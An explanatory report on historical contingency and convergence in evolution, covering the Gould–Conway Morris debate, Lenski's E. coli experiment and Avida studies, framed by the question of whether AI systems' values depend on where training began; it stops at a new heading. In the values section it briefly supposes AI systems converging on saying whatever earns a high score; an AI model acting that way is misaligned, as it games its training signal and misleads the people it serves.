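# Historical contingency and convergence in digital evolution, and what they suggest about the values of AI systems

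## The question and the systems it is asked about

An outcome is historically contingent if it depends on particular earlier states or events that could have been different. Convergence means reaching the same or a similar outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Most of the work on both comes from evolutionary biology, where the question is what would turn out the same if the process ran again or began somewhere else. Biologists have debated this for decades and tested it on bacteria and on computer programs that copy themselves. The question also applies to AI systems. Developers produce them by making a very long series of small changes to a partly random starting point, and it isn't obvious which features of the finished system were influenced by that starting point.

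### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

The best-known version of the question is a thought experiment from *Wonderful Life*, a 1989 book by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to any time and place in the past, erasing everything that had happened since, and letting it run again. Gould liked to rewind to the seas of the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils more than 500 million years old, because so many of the animals in it left no descendants. The philosopher John Beatty sets out the reasoning in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). If the few survivors were better adapted than the rest, the same animals would survive in every replay. Gould thought the extinctions were closer to a lottery among forms that were about equally fit. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate (the group that includes all vertebrates). In a replay, *Pikaia*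 might die out, and vertebrates would then never evolve.

Gould expected a replay of evolution to go "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken", and he put the chance of anything like human intelligence at "vanishingly small". Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* reproduces the passage. He meant that natural selection alone does not guarantee the actual outcome, not that the outcome has no explanation.

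Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, knew the same fossils and had once considered a similar idea. Beatty quotes him suggesting in 1985 that a rerun might have produced wiwaxiids, an extinct Burgess group, instead of molluscs. He later became the leading advocate of the opposing view. In *Life - just as we know it* (2003), he grants that the number of conceivable organisms is astronomical but argues that most of them would not work, so lineages that begin far apart end up at the same few solutions. The camera eye has evolved independently at least seven times and the compound eye at least four. Some lizards have placentas much like those of mammals. Each of the main features of a humanoid, from warm blood to tool use, has evolved more than once, so he concludes that another group would have evolved into something similar if our ancestors had failed. He thinks even the asteroid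 that killed the dinosaurs affected only the timing, because a later ice age would have given warm-blooded animals their opening anyway. American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) quotes him as saying, "The evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". In *What Is Convergent Evolution?*, an interview with Why Are We Here?, he guessed that a rerun would produce something like a human and even something like the conversation he was then having.

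Neither Gould nor Conway Morris had the evidence to settle the question. Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, remarks that Gould's argument rests largely on intuition. Conway Morris had a long list of convergences, but such a list is weak evidence without a count of the cases where convergence did not happen. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out how hard it is to say how often convergence happens. Their example of non-convergence is the aye-aye, a lemur that digs grubs out of dead wood as woodpeckers do, but with quite different anatomy, since primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers. Their overall reading of the evidence falls between the two views, with evolution repeating itself surprisingly well among close relatives and less well the longer two lineages have been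 apart.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same outcome. In a laboratory experiment that began with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and the biologists who ran the experiment traced this to particular earlier mutations. Conway Morris accepts that finding in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other micro-organisms can already use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild can pick up the ability on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass around. His point is fair but doesn't refute the experiment, since it was unlikely that this particular population would evolve to use citrate even though it was almost certain that some bacterium would. A claim that something would or would not evolve again has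 no clear meaning unless it specifies the outcome and how narrowly that outcome is defined.

It also helps to distinguish contingency from improbability. Dresow separates a minimal sense of contingency, in which an outcome could have been otherwise, from the usual sense in debates on evolution, in which the outcome was also unlikely. The definition at the start of this section requires an outcome to depend on an earlier event, and such an outcome can still be likely once that event has occurred.

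### Same start, different ends; different starts, different ends

Gould used "contingency" in two senses, which Beatty distinguished in a 2006 paper. In the unpredictability sense, evolution from the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In the causal-dependence sense, the outcome depends on the starting point.

Beatty illustrates the absence of causal dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. Gould held that lineages do keep traces of where they started. Whales and fish both lack legs, for good reasons, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have rudimentary pelvises, which selection has not entirely removed. The two senses of contingency also have different causes. Random mutations and the order in which they occur make evolution unpredictable,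 which weakens the past's influence on the future. Causal dependence strengthens that influence, and comes mainly from what an ancestor's body makes available for selection to work on.

Gould was inconsistent about how the tape should restart. In *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required* (2017), Beatty collects passages in which it restarts "from an identical starting point" and others in which someone must first "alter any early event, ever so slightly". He argues for the identical version because altering the start by hand hides where the first small difference comes from, which he considers the interesting part. Blount and colleagues suspect that Gould leaned toward the altered version, and they treat the two notions as facets of one thing. That seems fair as philosophy, but the difference is hard to ignore in the laboratory because each sense needs its own experiment.

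Experimenters can test for unpredictability by starting many copies of one ancestor in identical conditions and watching whether they diverge, which Blount and colleagues call a parallel replay experiment. They can test for causal dependence by putting populations that have already diverged into one new environment and watching whether they converge, which Blount and colleagues call a historical difference experiment. Neither design can replace the other. If a hundred copies of one ancestor all evolve the same trait, that doesn't show whether a different ancestor would have evolved it. If two different ancestors, run once each, end up different, the cause may be ancestry or chance. Separating the two requires several ancestors with several replicates of each. This design also lets experimenters measure how much adaptation, chance and history each contributed to a trait's evolution.

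### Avida

Nobody can rewind a wild population and let it evolve again, and evolution experiments take years even with bacteria. Researchers therefore also use digital organisms, which are computer programs that evolve because they copy themselves with errors and compete with one another. Thomas Ray built the first successful system of this kind, Tierra, in the early 1990s. Much of the research on contingency uses Avida, which Charles Ofria, C. Titus Brown and Chris Adami began in 1993. Ofria and Wilke report in *Avida* that an ordinary desktop computer of their day could take 10,000 digital organisms through 20,000 generations in a day, while an experiment on that scale took over a decade with bacteria. They also report that an experimenter can read every bit of memory without disturbing anything.

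An Avida genome is a circular list of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Each organism has its own simulated processor, with a few slots that hold 32-bit numbers. The processor works through the list in order and then starts again from the top. Every sequence of instructions is a valid program, so a mutation can make a genome useless but can't make it invalid.

To reproduce, an organism must execute an instruction that sets aside empty memory, another that copies the genome into that memory one instruction at a time, and a third that splits off the copy as a new organism. The copying instruction must sit in a loop, and it is designed to occasionally write a random instruction instead of the correct one. In the best-known Avida experiment, reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), the ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled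 the copying and 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.0025 chance of being wrong, and each new genome had a 0.05 chance of gaining an instruction and a 0.05 chance of losing one. The average was therefore 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per birth, or roughly one mutation for every four or five offspring.

Lenski and colleagues limited space to a grid of 3,600 cells, each holding one organism. A newborn goes at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, and whatever was living there dies. Genomes that copy themselves faster therefore crowd out slower ones, without the experimenter ever deciding which genome is fitter.

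The experimenter decides how organisms can earn extra processor time. An organism can take in numbers, compute with them and output a result. If all 32 bits of the result match the answer to one of nine logic functions, the organism's processor speeds up. The speed-up is 2-fold for the easiest functions, NOT and NAND, and rises through 4, 8 and 16 to 32-fold for the hardest, EQU, which checks whether two inputs agree at each bit position. An organism can receive each reward only once in its life, and the rewards multiply, so performing both NAND and EQU gives a 64-fold speed-up. The instruction set's only logical operator is nand, so organisms must build every other function from it. EQU needs at least five nands and a good deal of supporting code. The ancestor can perform none of the nine functions, and no single mutation enables it to perform even the simplest.

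Avida measures time in updates. In one update, each organism executes about 30 instructions on average. Lenski and colleagues ran each population for 100,000 updates, or about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's rate of replication. Replicates in the same environment differed only in their random seed, which is about as close to Gould's "identical starting point" as an experiment is likely to get.

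### Genetic algorithms and neural networks

A genetic algorithm uses a process modeled on evolution to solve a problem that someone has set. Ofria and Wilke describe the steps: create random candidate solutions, score each one, select a subset largely by score, vary them by random changes or by recombining their parts, and repeat from the scoring step until a solution is good enough. A candidate might be a string of bits that encodes a delivery route or the shape of an antenna. In a genetic algorithm, an outside program scores the candidates and reproduces the good ones. Avida organisms have to copy themselves, so one that cannot do so leaves no offspring, even if it does arithmetic well.

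A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with initialisation, which sets the weights to small random values. The network then receives some data and produces an output, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how wrong the output is. The gradient, ∇L, gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η∇L, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This process repeats many times with further batches of data. For the language models behind today's chatbots and agents, the first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training,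 developers train the model further on examples of the conduct they want and on scores for its own attempts, which come from people, other models or automatic checks. This turns a text predictor into an assistant with recognisable habits. Unlike digital evolution, training usually involves one network rather than a population, and nothing reproduces.

### Peaks, valleys and a mutation that comes too soon

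If selection always pushes towards higher fitness, it is not obvious why a starting point would ever leave a lasting mark. The usual tool for thinking about this is the fitness landscape, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It assigns to every possible genome its reproductive success, pictured as height. Genomes one mutation apart are neighbours, and selection moves a population uphill. On a landscape with a single peak, every uphill path leads to the top, so the population ends up in the same place wherever it starts, like Beatty's marble except that it climbs instead of rolling down.

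Other landscapes have several peaks because of epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Three mutations, A, B and C, with invented fitness values, can illustrate this.

| Mutations present | Fitness |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| A | 1.10 |
| B | 1.10 |
| C | 1.20 |
| A and B | 1.30 |
| A and C | 1.05 |
| B and C | 1.05 |
| A, B and C | 1.50 |

Each mutation increases fitness on its own, and all three together give the highest fitness. They can be acquired in six orders. On a smooth landscape, fitness would rise at every step in all six, but here it does so in only two: A then B then C, and B then A then C. A population that acquires C first has a fitness of 1.20 and is on a lower peak, because every change available to it, including losing C, reduces fitness.

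The example also shows that one of Beatty's two senses can hold without the other. Suppose that a population moves to any fitter neighbour with equal probability. From the genome with no mutations, a third of replays then get stuck at C and two thirds reach ABC, so the same start can lead to different ends. Now suppose that the population always moves to the fittest neighbour, a rule that Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, call a greedy or gradient walk. Every replay from the genome with no mutations now ends at C, and every replay that starts with A already in place ends at ABC. The outcome is perfectly repeatable from each start, but it depends on which start is used. An experimenter who ran only parallel replays from a single genome would see identical results and might well conclude that history doesn't matter.

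The interaction between A and C is called reciprocal sign epistasis because each turns from helpful to harmful when the other is present. Srivastava and colleagues note that a landscape without neutral mutations can have more than one peak only if it contains this kind of interaction. Interactions in which only one of the pair changes sign are less restrictive. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026), which compares landscapes measured in the laboratory, reports that these milder interactions close direct routes but open some indirect ones, on which a population gains a mutation and later drops it, though these detours do not make up for the routes lost.

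A neutral trait is one whose variation makes little or no difference to reproductive success. If a fourth mutation, D, had no effect on fitness in any of the eight rows, selection would neither spread it nor remove it. Replicates could then differ in D indefinitely, and descendants of a founder that had it might carry it for a very long time. But neutrality can be temporary. If D does nothing for a population at C but raises the fitness of A and C together to 1.25, a population at C that acquires D by drift can then leave the lower peak by gaining A.

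Real populations occasionally cross a valley, as Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, so "blocked" in the toy example is too strong a word for them. Lenski and colleagues documented one such crossing in Avida by tracing a single lineage through the 111 mutational steps from the ancestor to the first organism able to perform EQU. Forty-five steps raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU was among the most harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that genome, and one of them produced the mutation that gave rise to EQU. When the experimenters undid the harmful step, EQU disappeared too.

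### What "values" means for an AI system

In this report, an AI system's values are the stable pattern in what it prefers, pursues and refuses across situations. A model has a value against fraud if it declines to help with fraud in every language, for every customer and when nobody seems to be checking, but not if it refuses blunt requests and helps with polite ones. This definition does not depend on whether the system has inner experience.

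Whether such patterns depend on where training began affects where people should put their effort. If the effects of the starting point persist, early choices matter a great deal, including the text used in pretraining, the first examples of good conduct and perhaps even the random initial weights. Researchers call this path dependence in training, meaning that a trained model's behaviour is sensitive to details of how training went. Early mistakes would then be hard to correct, and systems that help to train their successors could pass them on. If the effects of the starting point fade, behaviour depends on later pressures, such as the scores used in post-training, customer demands or competition between developers, and a careful start would give little protection.

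Neither convergence nor contingency is good news by itself. Convergence is welcome if systems converge on honesty, but much less so if they converge on a readiness to say whatever earns a high score. The answer may also differ among a single system's values. In evolution, selection acts strongly on some traits and hardly at all on others, and a trait under weak selection can still resemble the founder's long after other traits have changed. If training works in a similar way, the starting point should show most in the values that no later stage rewards or penalises.

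## Measuring how much history, chance and selection each contribute

Biologists first separated these three contributions in bacteria taken from one very long experiment. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist then at the University of California, Irvine, started it on February 24, 1988, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. He planned to run it for 2,000 generations, but it had reached 82,000 when it resumed at Michigan State in September 2025 after three years in Texas, according to Barrick (2025) in *LTEE Updates*.

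### Twelve flasks and a freezer

The experiment consists of 12 flasks of *E. coli* living on a small amount of glucose. Every day someone moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, at about 500 million cells per flask. Each population therefore grows a hundredfold a day, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, or generations.

Lenski explains the choices behind this setup in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. The most important choice for measuring repeatability was to grow each population from a single cell of the same strain. Earlier selection experiments mostly used fruit flies or other multicellular organisms and began with a genetically mixed population, so replicates could respond alike because they inherited the same useful variants. Lenski's populations began with no genetic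 variation, so a beneficial mutation that spread in two flasks arose separately in each. There were 12 populations because the lab's shaking incubators hold flasks in multiples of 12.

The lab also freezes a sample of every population every 500 generations, and the bacteria survive freezing. Researchers can therefore thaw an ancestor and let it compete with its descendants under the conditions of the experiment. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates as they compete. If the descendants double 7.2 times while the ancestor doubles 6 times, the descendants' relative fitness is 1.2. Only six of the 12 lines could use another sugar, arabinose, at the start. This difference doesn't affect fitness in the flasks, but the two types form colonies of different colours on a test plate, so researchers can count the competitors separately.

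### Three ways to rerun evolution

The 12 flasks are a parallel replay experiment. The freezer makes a second design possible, which Blount and colleagues call an analytic replay experiment. Researchers take frozen samples from several points in a population's past, restart evolution from each, and count how often a particular outcome returns. If it returns from late samples but never from early ones, something that happened in between made it more likely. Biologists used this method to trace citrate use in one of the flasks to earlier mutations. The third design is the historical difference experiment. Populations first build up different histories, which can happen in separate flasks, in different environments or in the wild, and then all evolve in the same environment.

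An analytic replay can also fail to reproduce an outcome. In the citrate-using population, a minority of cells that could not use citrate survived alongside the majority for over 10,000 generations and then died out. Lenski's group restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier samples, and the extinction did not happen again in any of the 40. Lenski thinks impure water, or some other accident such as soap left in a flask, may have caused it. Restarting from a frozen sample would not repeat such an accident.

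Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies, of which 35 used parallel replays, 14 used historical differences and only 5 used analytic replays. A few used more than one design.

### From glucose to maltose

Travisano, Mongold, Bennett and Lenski published the first historical difference experiment to explicitly measure history's effect in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995). They took one clone from each of the 12 lines after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. These 36 populations evolved for 1,000 generations in the same medium, but with maltose instead of glucose.

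The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Repeatability of Evolution* reports that the lines' performance varied at least ten times as much on maltose as on glucose, even though a maltose molecule is just two glucose units joined together. Changes that had made little difference on glucose made a large difference on maltose. The second phase of the experiment tested whether the differences among the lines would last.

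To separate the contributions, the experimenters treat each measurement as a sum:

trait = grand mean + ancestor effect + replicate effect + error

Measurement k of population j, descended from ancestor i, is y_ijk = μ + a_i + r_ij + e_ijk. The grand mean μ is the average over all populations. The ancestor effect a_i is how far the average of the populations descended from ancestor i lies from μ. The replicate effect r_ij is how far population j lies from that average, and e_ijk is the error in a single measurement.

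Adaptation is the change in μ over the second phase. History is the standard deviation of the ancestor effects, and chance is the standard deviation of the replicate effects. All of them are in the trait's own units, so an experimenter can compare them directly. The standard way to estimate history and chance is a nested analysis of variance, "nested" because each replicate belongs to one ancestor only. If there is no measurement error and each ancestor has n replicates, the calculation is short:

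chance² = the average variance among replicates of the same ancestor

history² = the variance among the ancestors' average descendants − chance² / n

The subtraction is needed because averages of a few replicates differ a little by luck, even when ancestry has no effect at all.

Here is an invented example with three ancestors and two replicates of each. One trait is under strong selection and the other is neutral.

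| | Ancestors | Descendants under strong selection | Descendants, neutral trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor 1 | 2 | 9, 10 | 1, 3 |
| Ancestor 2 | 4 | 10, 10 | 4, 4 |
| Ancestor 3 | 6 | 10, 11 | 5, 7 |
| Grand mean | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Adaptation | | 6 | 0 |
| Chance | | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| History | 2 | 0.29 | 1.83 |

Under strong selection, the variances within the three pairs are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. They average 1/3, and the square root of that, 0.58, is the chance component. The pair means are 9.5, 10 and 10.5, which have a variance of 0.25. Subtracting half of 1/3 leaves 0.083, and the square root of that, 0.29, is the history component. It began at 2, the standard deviation of 2, 4 and 6, so selection has removed most of it.

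For the neutral trait, the variances within pairs are 2, 0 and 2, so chance contributes 1.15. The pairs average 2, 4 and 6, the same as their ancestors, but history contributes 1.83 instead of 2 because the correction subtracts the part of the spread expected from chance.

Measurements have error, so experimenters measure each population several times and subtract the error in the same way. They also need many ancestors, because a few give only an imprecise estimate of how much ancestors vary. If the ancestors' true values follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three ancestors runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With 12 ancestors, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

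In the maltose experiment, history's effect on fitness fell to about 25% of its initial value within 1,000 generations. Most of history's effect on cell size remained in the same populations over the same period.

The likely reason is that selection acted directly on growth in maltose and only loosely on size. *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* (Lenski and Travisano 1995, first published in 1994) examined the link between fitness and cell size on glucose. Within a single line, fitness rose over the generations by about 1.06 for each extra femtolitre of cell volume. But across different lines at the same moment, the slope was only 0.19, not distinguishable from zero, so a line with larger cells than the others was not reliably fitter. Selection for fitness would therefore have done little to bring the lines to a common size.

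The word "adaptation" can be misleading here, because it means only a shared change in the average. All 12 lines evolved larger cells, so cell size shows plenty of "adaptation" on glucose, even though larger cells may have been a side effect of other changes that selection favoured.

### How different identical lines become

Lenski and Travisano mainly studied how far the 12 original lines had diverged after 10,000 generations on glucose. Average fitness had risen by 0.48 relative to the ancestor, with a standard deviation among lines of 0.05. Average cell volume had grown by 0.44 femtolitres, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The effect of chance was therefore about a tenth as large as that of adaptation in fitness, and about a third as large in cell size.

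The lines differed only slightly in fitness, but any difference is surprising, because they lived in the same environment and selection acted on fitness more directly than on anything else. Each population had gone through about 7.5 × 10¹¹ cell divisions, and Lenski and Travisano calculated that each possible single-letter change in the genome had occurred, on average, more than 100 times in each flask. A lack of the right mutations therefore doesn't explain the differences. They suggest that the order in which mutations arose does, since a change that helps in the short run can lead to a dead end.

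After 2,000 generations, the slower lines might still have caught up soon. By 10,000 generations, Lenski and Travisano thought this very unlikely. Fitness was rising by only 0.008 per 1,000 generations, compared with 0.108 early on, and the fitter lines were improving faster than the less fit ones. Lenski and Travisano concluded that the lines had approached separate fitness peaks of unequal height and had largely run out of ways to become much better adapted.

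They were right that the differences would last but wrong that improvement was nearly over. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the lines. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. Of two curves fitted to the earlier data, one that levels off at a maximum predicted a rise of only 1.3%, while one that keeps rising ever more slowly, without a ceiling, predicted 3.9%. The lines seem to be still climbing by different routes rather than sitting on separate peaks.

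The standard deviation in fitness among the nine lines was still about 5%. Part of this variation came from three lines that had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, and these were the three fittest. Another line had the lowest fitness and also improved the least, although a line that is behind would normally have more room to improve. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues think it is stuck in a region of the fitness landscape with fewer or smaller opportunities for improvement. The other five lines had no such unusual features but still differed by 1 to 2%. These differences are tiny, but they were far too consistent over dozens of repeated assays to be measurement error.

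How repeatable the Long-Term Evolution Experiment looks also depends on what one compares. All 12 lines acquired mutations in the same three genes, but the exact mutations differ in almost every case. When researchers compared gene activity across the whole genome in two of the lines after 20,000 generations, they found the two more like each other than like their ancestor. They traced many of the shared changes to a mutation in the gene *spoT* in one of the two lines. Eight of the 12 lines had mutations in that gene, but the other line in the comparison did not, and had reached a very similar pattern of gene activity through a mutation elsewhere.

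More recent work has found the same mixture. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) disrupted genes across the genomes of the ancestor and of lines from generation 50,000, and measured how each disruption affected fitness. Many of the effects had changed, often in parallel across lines, as had the set of genes the bacteria needed to survive. This matters for contingency because the effects of possible mutations determine how a population can evolve next. If those effects shift in the same direction in every line, the lines may continue to have similar options even though their genomes differ. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026) describes a similar pattern in experimental evolution generally, with predictable gains in fitness and mostly unpredictable mutations.

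Very small genomes can be an exception. *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment* (Regoes, 2026) reports on four separate populations of a bacteria-infecting virus over 412 generations. The populations mostly ended up with different sets of genomes, but several complete genomes evolved independently in more than one population. Standard methods for reconstructing a population's past from its genes falsely indicated that viruses had migrated between the populations. In nature, where nobody keeps populations separate, convergence and shared ancestry can be hard to tell apart.

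### Limits of the measurement

The size of the history component depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose three ancestors score 1, 2 and 4 and their descendants score 10, 20 and 40. The differences due to history have grown tenfold in raw units but have not changed on a logarithmic scale. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that commonly used measures of microbial fitness also give different results, which can affect a study's conclusions. A figure such as the 25% from the maltose experiment is therefore specific to one way of measuring fitness.

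A small chance component doesn't rule out contingency either. If every replicate acquires mutation A and then mutation B, the replicates end up identical and the chance component is zero, even if B is only useful to a cell that already has A. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports very strong parallelism together with frequent contingency of this sort. To detect it, researchers have to replay evolution from before and after A, or put B into a genome that lacks A.

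The most serious limit is the short time an experiment can cover. In 1944 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson complained that experiments might show what happens to a hundred rats in ten years under simple conditions, but not what happened to a billion rats over ten million years under changing conditions. Lenski and Travisano quote him and concede that their experiment was short and its environment simple.

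The maltose experiment covered an even shorter history. According to Lenski, a line had accumulated about 7.5 mutations on average by generation 2,000, so two of the clones that founded the maltose populations would have differed at only about 15 places in a genome of roughly five million letters. Selection largely overcame the effect of those differences on fitness, but we can infer very little from that about lineages that have been apart for millions of years and differ in how their bodies are built. A single measurement at 1,000 generations also can't show whether the remaining 25% would have disappeared with more time.

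Experiments with more distant relatives give mixed results. Blount and colleagues describe one in which *E. coli* strains from different host animals adapted to a glucose medium at different rates, which their initial fitness in that medium did not fully explain. In another, researchers crossed two very different strains of yeast and let 230 of the offspring evolve. Later adaptation strongly tended to erase the differences among them, though how completely depended slightly on which genes a strain had inherited. Blount and colleagues suggest that convergence weakens with differences in the populations' past environments as well as with time apart.

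## When selection erases the starting point and when it does not

In the maltose experiment, the bacterial lines had evolved apart for only 2,000 generations before moving to the new sugar. Travisano and his coauthors guessed that after a much longer separation "the footprint of history might eventually become too deep to be obscured", even by intense selection. Avida is well suited to testing this guess because the experimenter controls exactly how much the old and new environments have in common.

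### A change of rewards

Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, applied the maltose design to Avida. They evolved eight populations in each starting environment for 20,000 updates and made five copies of every population. The copies then spent another 10,000 updates in either a similar or a dissimilar environment. They adapted quickly, and adaptation became the main influence on their fitness, though the population a copy came from still had a significant effect. That effect was larger, and adaptation slower, when the new environment was similar to the old one. History and chance, however, accounted for most of the variation in genome length.

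A later and much larger experiment also found that a familiar environment preserves more of the past than an unfamiliar one, and it gives a better idea of why.

### Three depths of history

Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, varied how similar the old and new environments were and how long populations had evolved in the old one. They started ten populations from one ancestor with 100 instructions, which could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The populations evolved separately for 500,000 updates, or about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 functions. An offspring of the ancestor had about 0.8 mutations on average, more than three times as many as in the EQU experiment. They took the most common genome from each population at 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, and called these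 histories shallow, intermediate and deep.

Each of the 30 genomes then founded ten new populations in each of two environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for 100,000 updates. The "Overlapping" environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones. The "Orthogonal" environment rewarded only the 38 new ones. To make the two sets about equally hard, Bundy and colleagues listed all 76 functions so that neighbours were of similar difficulty, then assigned them alternately to the two sets.

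Although the ten original populations had the same ancestor and environment, their fitness differed by several orders of magnitude by the end of the first phase, so the experimenters measured it on a logarithmic scale. Genome length had hardly changed. Seven populations ended with slightly longer genomes than the ancestor's, and three with somewhat shorter genomes.

The second phase gave these results:

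| | Overlapping environment | Orthogonal environment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, shallow history | Adaptation several times larger than history | Adaptation largest, then chance, then history |
| Fitness, deep history | History as large as adaptation or slightly larger | Adaptation still larger than history |
| Genome length | History and chance large, adaptation small | History and chance large, no significant adaptation |

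The two environments produced much the same pattern when history was shallow, but they differed as it deepened. In the Overlapping environment, the contribution of adaptation to fitness fell and that of history rose until they were about equal. In the Orthogonal environment, history's contribution also rose, but adaptation's did not fall. Even with the deepest history, adaptation's contribution exceeded history's within a few thousand updates in the Orthogonal environment, but had still not done so after 100,000 updates in the Overlapping environment.

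Bundy and colleagues tested this contrast separately for each of the ten original populations. For each environment, they divided the average fitness gain after a shallow history by the gain after a deep one. They then subtracted the Orthogonal ratio from the Overlapping ratio. For example, hypothetical gains of 6 and 3 in the Overlapping environment and 4 and 4 in the Orthogonal one would give 6/3 − 4/4 = 1. The difference was positive for all ten populations. If the environment made no difference, positive and negative results would be equally likely, and the probability of all ten having the same sign would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

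In his dissertation, *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (2021), Bundy reran the second phase with the shallow and deep founders and got nearly identical estimates, so luck in that phase is not a plausible explanation. But the founders in the rerun came from the same ten original populations. With so few populations, the estimate of history's effect is imprecise, and "as large as adaptation" is only approximate.

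In the older study, Wagenaar and Adami found that similarity mattered after only 20,000 updates of history, a depth at which Bundy and colleagues saw little difference between the environments. The length of the second phase probably explains this apparent disagreement. The first phase was twice as long as the second in the older study, while a shallow history in the newer one was only a fifth as long as the second phase. The effect of a history may depend on its length relative to the time available for overriding it.

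### Why shared rewards preserve the past

Rewards in Avida multiply, so invented numbers can illustrate the main mechanism. Suppose every rewarded function doubles an organism's speed, and one founder performs 10 of the old functions while another performs 20. In the Overlapping environment, the second founder starts out 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times fitter. If both lineages gain 12 new functions, each becomes about 4,000 times faster, and the second is still about 1,000 times fitter than the first. In the Orthogonal environment, the old functions are not rewarded, so the founders start equally fit, and their lineages are still equally fit after each gains 12 new functions.

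Selection also preserves the lead in the Overlapping environment, where a mutation that destroys one old function halves an organism's fitness, so its descendants soon disappear. In the Orthogonal environment, the same mutation may not reduce fitness at all. Bundy and colleagues describe the shared rewards as an evolutionary "bridge" over which lineages carry their earlier adaptations. Populations with a deep history had acquired more of these adaptations, and they also differed more from one another in how many they had.

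Old functions can also affect new ones. Organisms often build a new function from instructions that already do something else. If the old function is still rewarded, selection keeps those instructions, along with whatever now depends on them, and further changes have to work around them. Otherwise, instructions used only for the old function are free to change. The founders in Bundy's analysis could perform between 5 and 50 functions. Since the old environment rewarded only 38, some of the 50 must have evolved as by-products. Founders with a deep history therefore had a small initial advantage even in the Orthogonal environment, but selection for the new functions soon outweighed it.

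It is less clear how strongly such shared instructions constrain a lineage. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, found that even strongly overlapping genes usually did not constrain adaptation for long, because new mutations kept providing ways around the constraint. This suggests that the effects of history persisted in the Overlapping environment mainly because the old functions were still rewarded, and less because the organisms' code had become impossible to rearrange.

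### Less left to gain

A simpler explanation for part of the result is that well-adapted populations have less room for improvement, which could by itself make adaptation shrink with depth. A founder that already performs 50 of the 76 functions has only 26 left to gain in the Overlapping environment, while one that performs 5 has 71. Bundy gives this explanation himself, writing that the lineages with a deep history had a head start and "fewer remaining opportunities".

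The test with p = 0.002 compares only how much fitness the populations gained, so it can't rule out the possibility that only room for improvement mattered. Founders generally could not perform the functions that the Orthogonal environment rewarded, so they had a lot to gain there at every depth. If only room for improvement mattered, we would also expect depth to make little difference there.

Bundy then looked for signs that new functions came at the expense of old ones. In his rerun, he took the most common final genome from each population and compared its fitness with its founder's in the new and old environments. All 400 genomes had become fitter in the new environment. Among lineages in the Overlapping environment, 6% of those with a shallow history had become less fit in the old environment, compared with 52% of those with a deep history. In the Orthogonal environment, the figures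 were 86% and 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 52% figure suggests that lineages with a deep history often damaged an old function in gaining a new one, which would be a constraint. But lineages with a shallow history had yet to discover many of the old functions. Each discovery raised their fitness in both environments and could have hidden similar damage elsewhere, so these figures don't settle the matter either.

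The Orthogonal environment provides clearer evidence on whether genetic systems "age" and become "less forgiving of major restructuring", as Gould speculated they might. Populations with a deep history adapted to it about as much as those with a shallow one, so the longer history had not made their genomes rigid in general.

Over the period the experiment covers, adaptation probably shrank mostly because there was less left to gain, and history's contribution probably grew mostly because selection maintained the old functions. Having less left to gain would not explain history's growth, because populations that started behind would have more to gain and would catch up. In the Overlapping environment, the differences between founders were still present in their descendants after 100,000 updates. The populations had not levelled off even at the end of the first phase, so these differences might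 have closed later. An experiment could separate the two effects by using founders that are equally fit in the new environment but have spent different lengths of time apart.

### Strains from the wild

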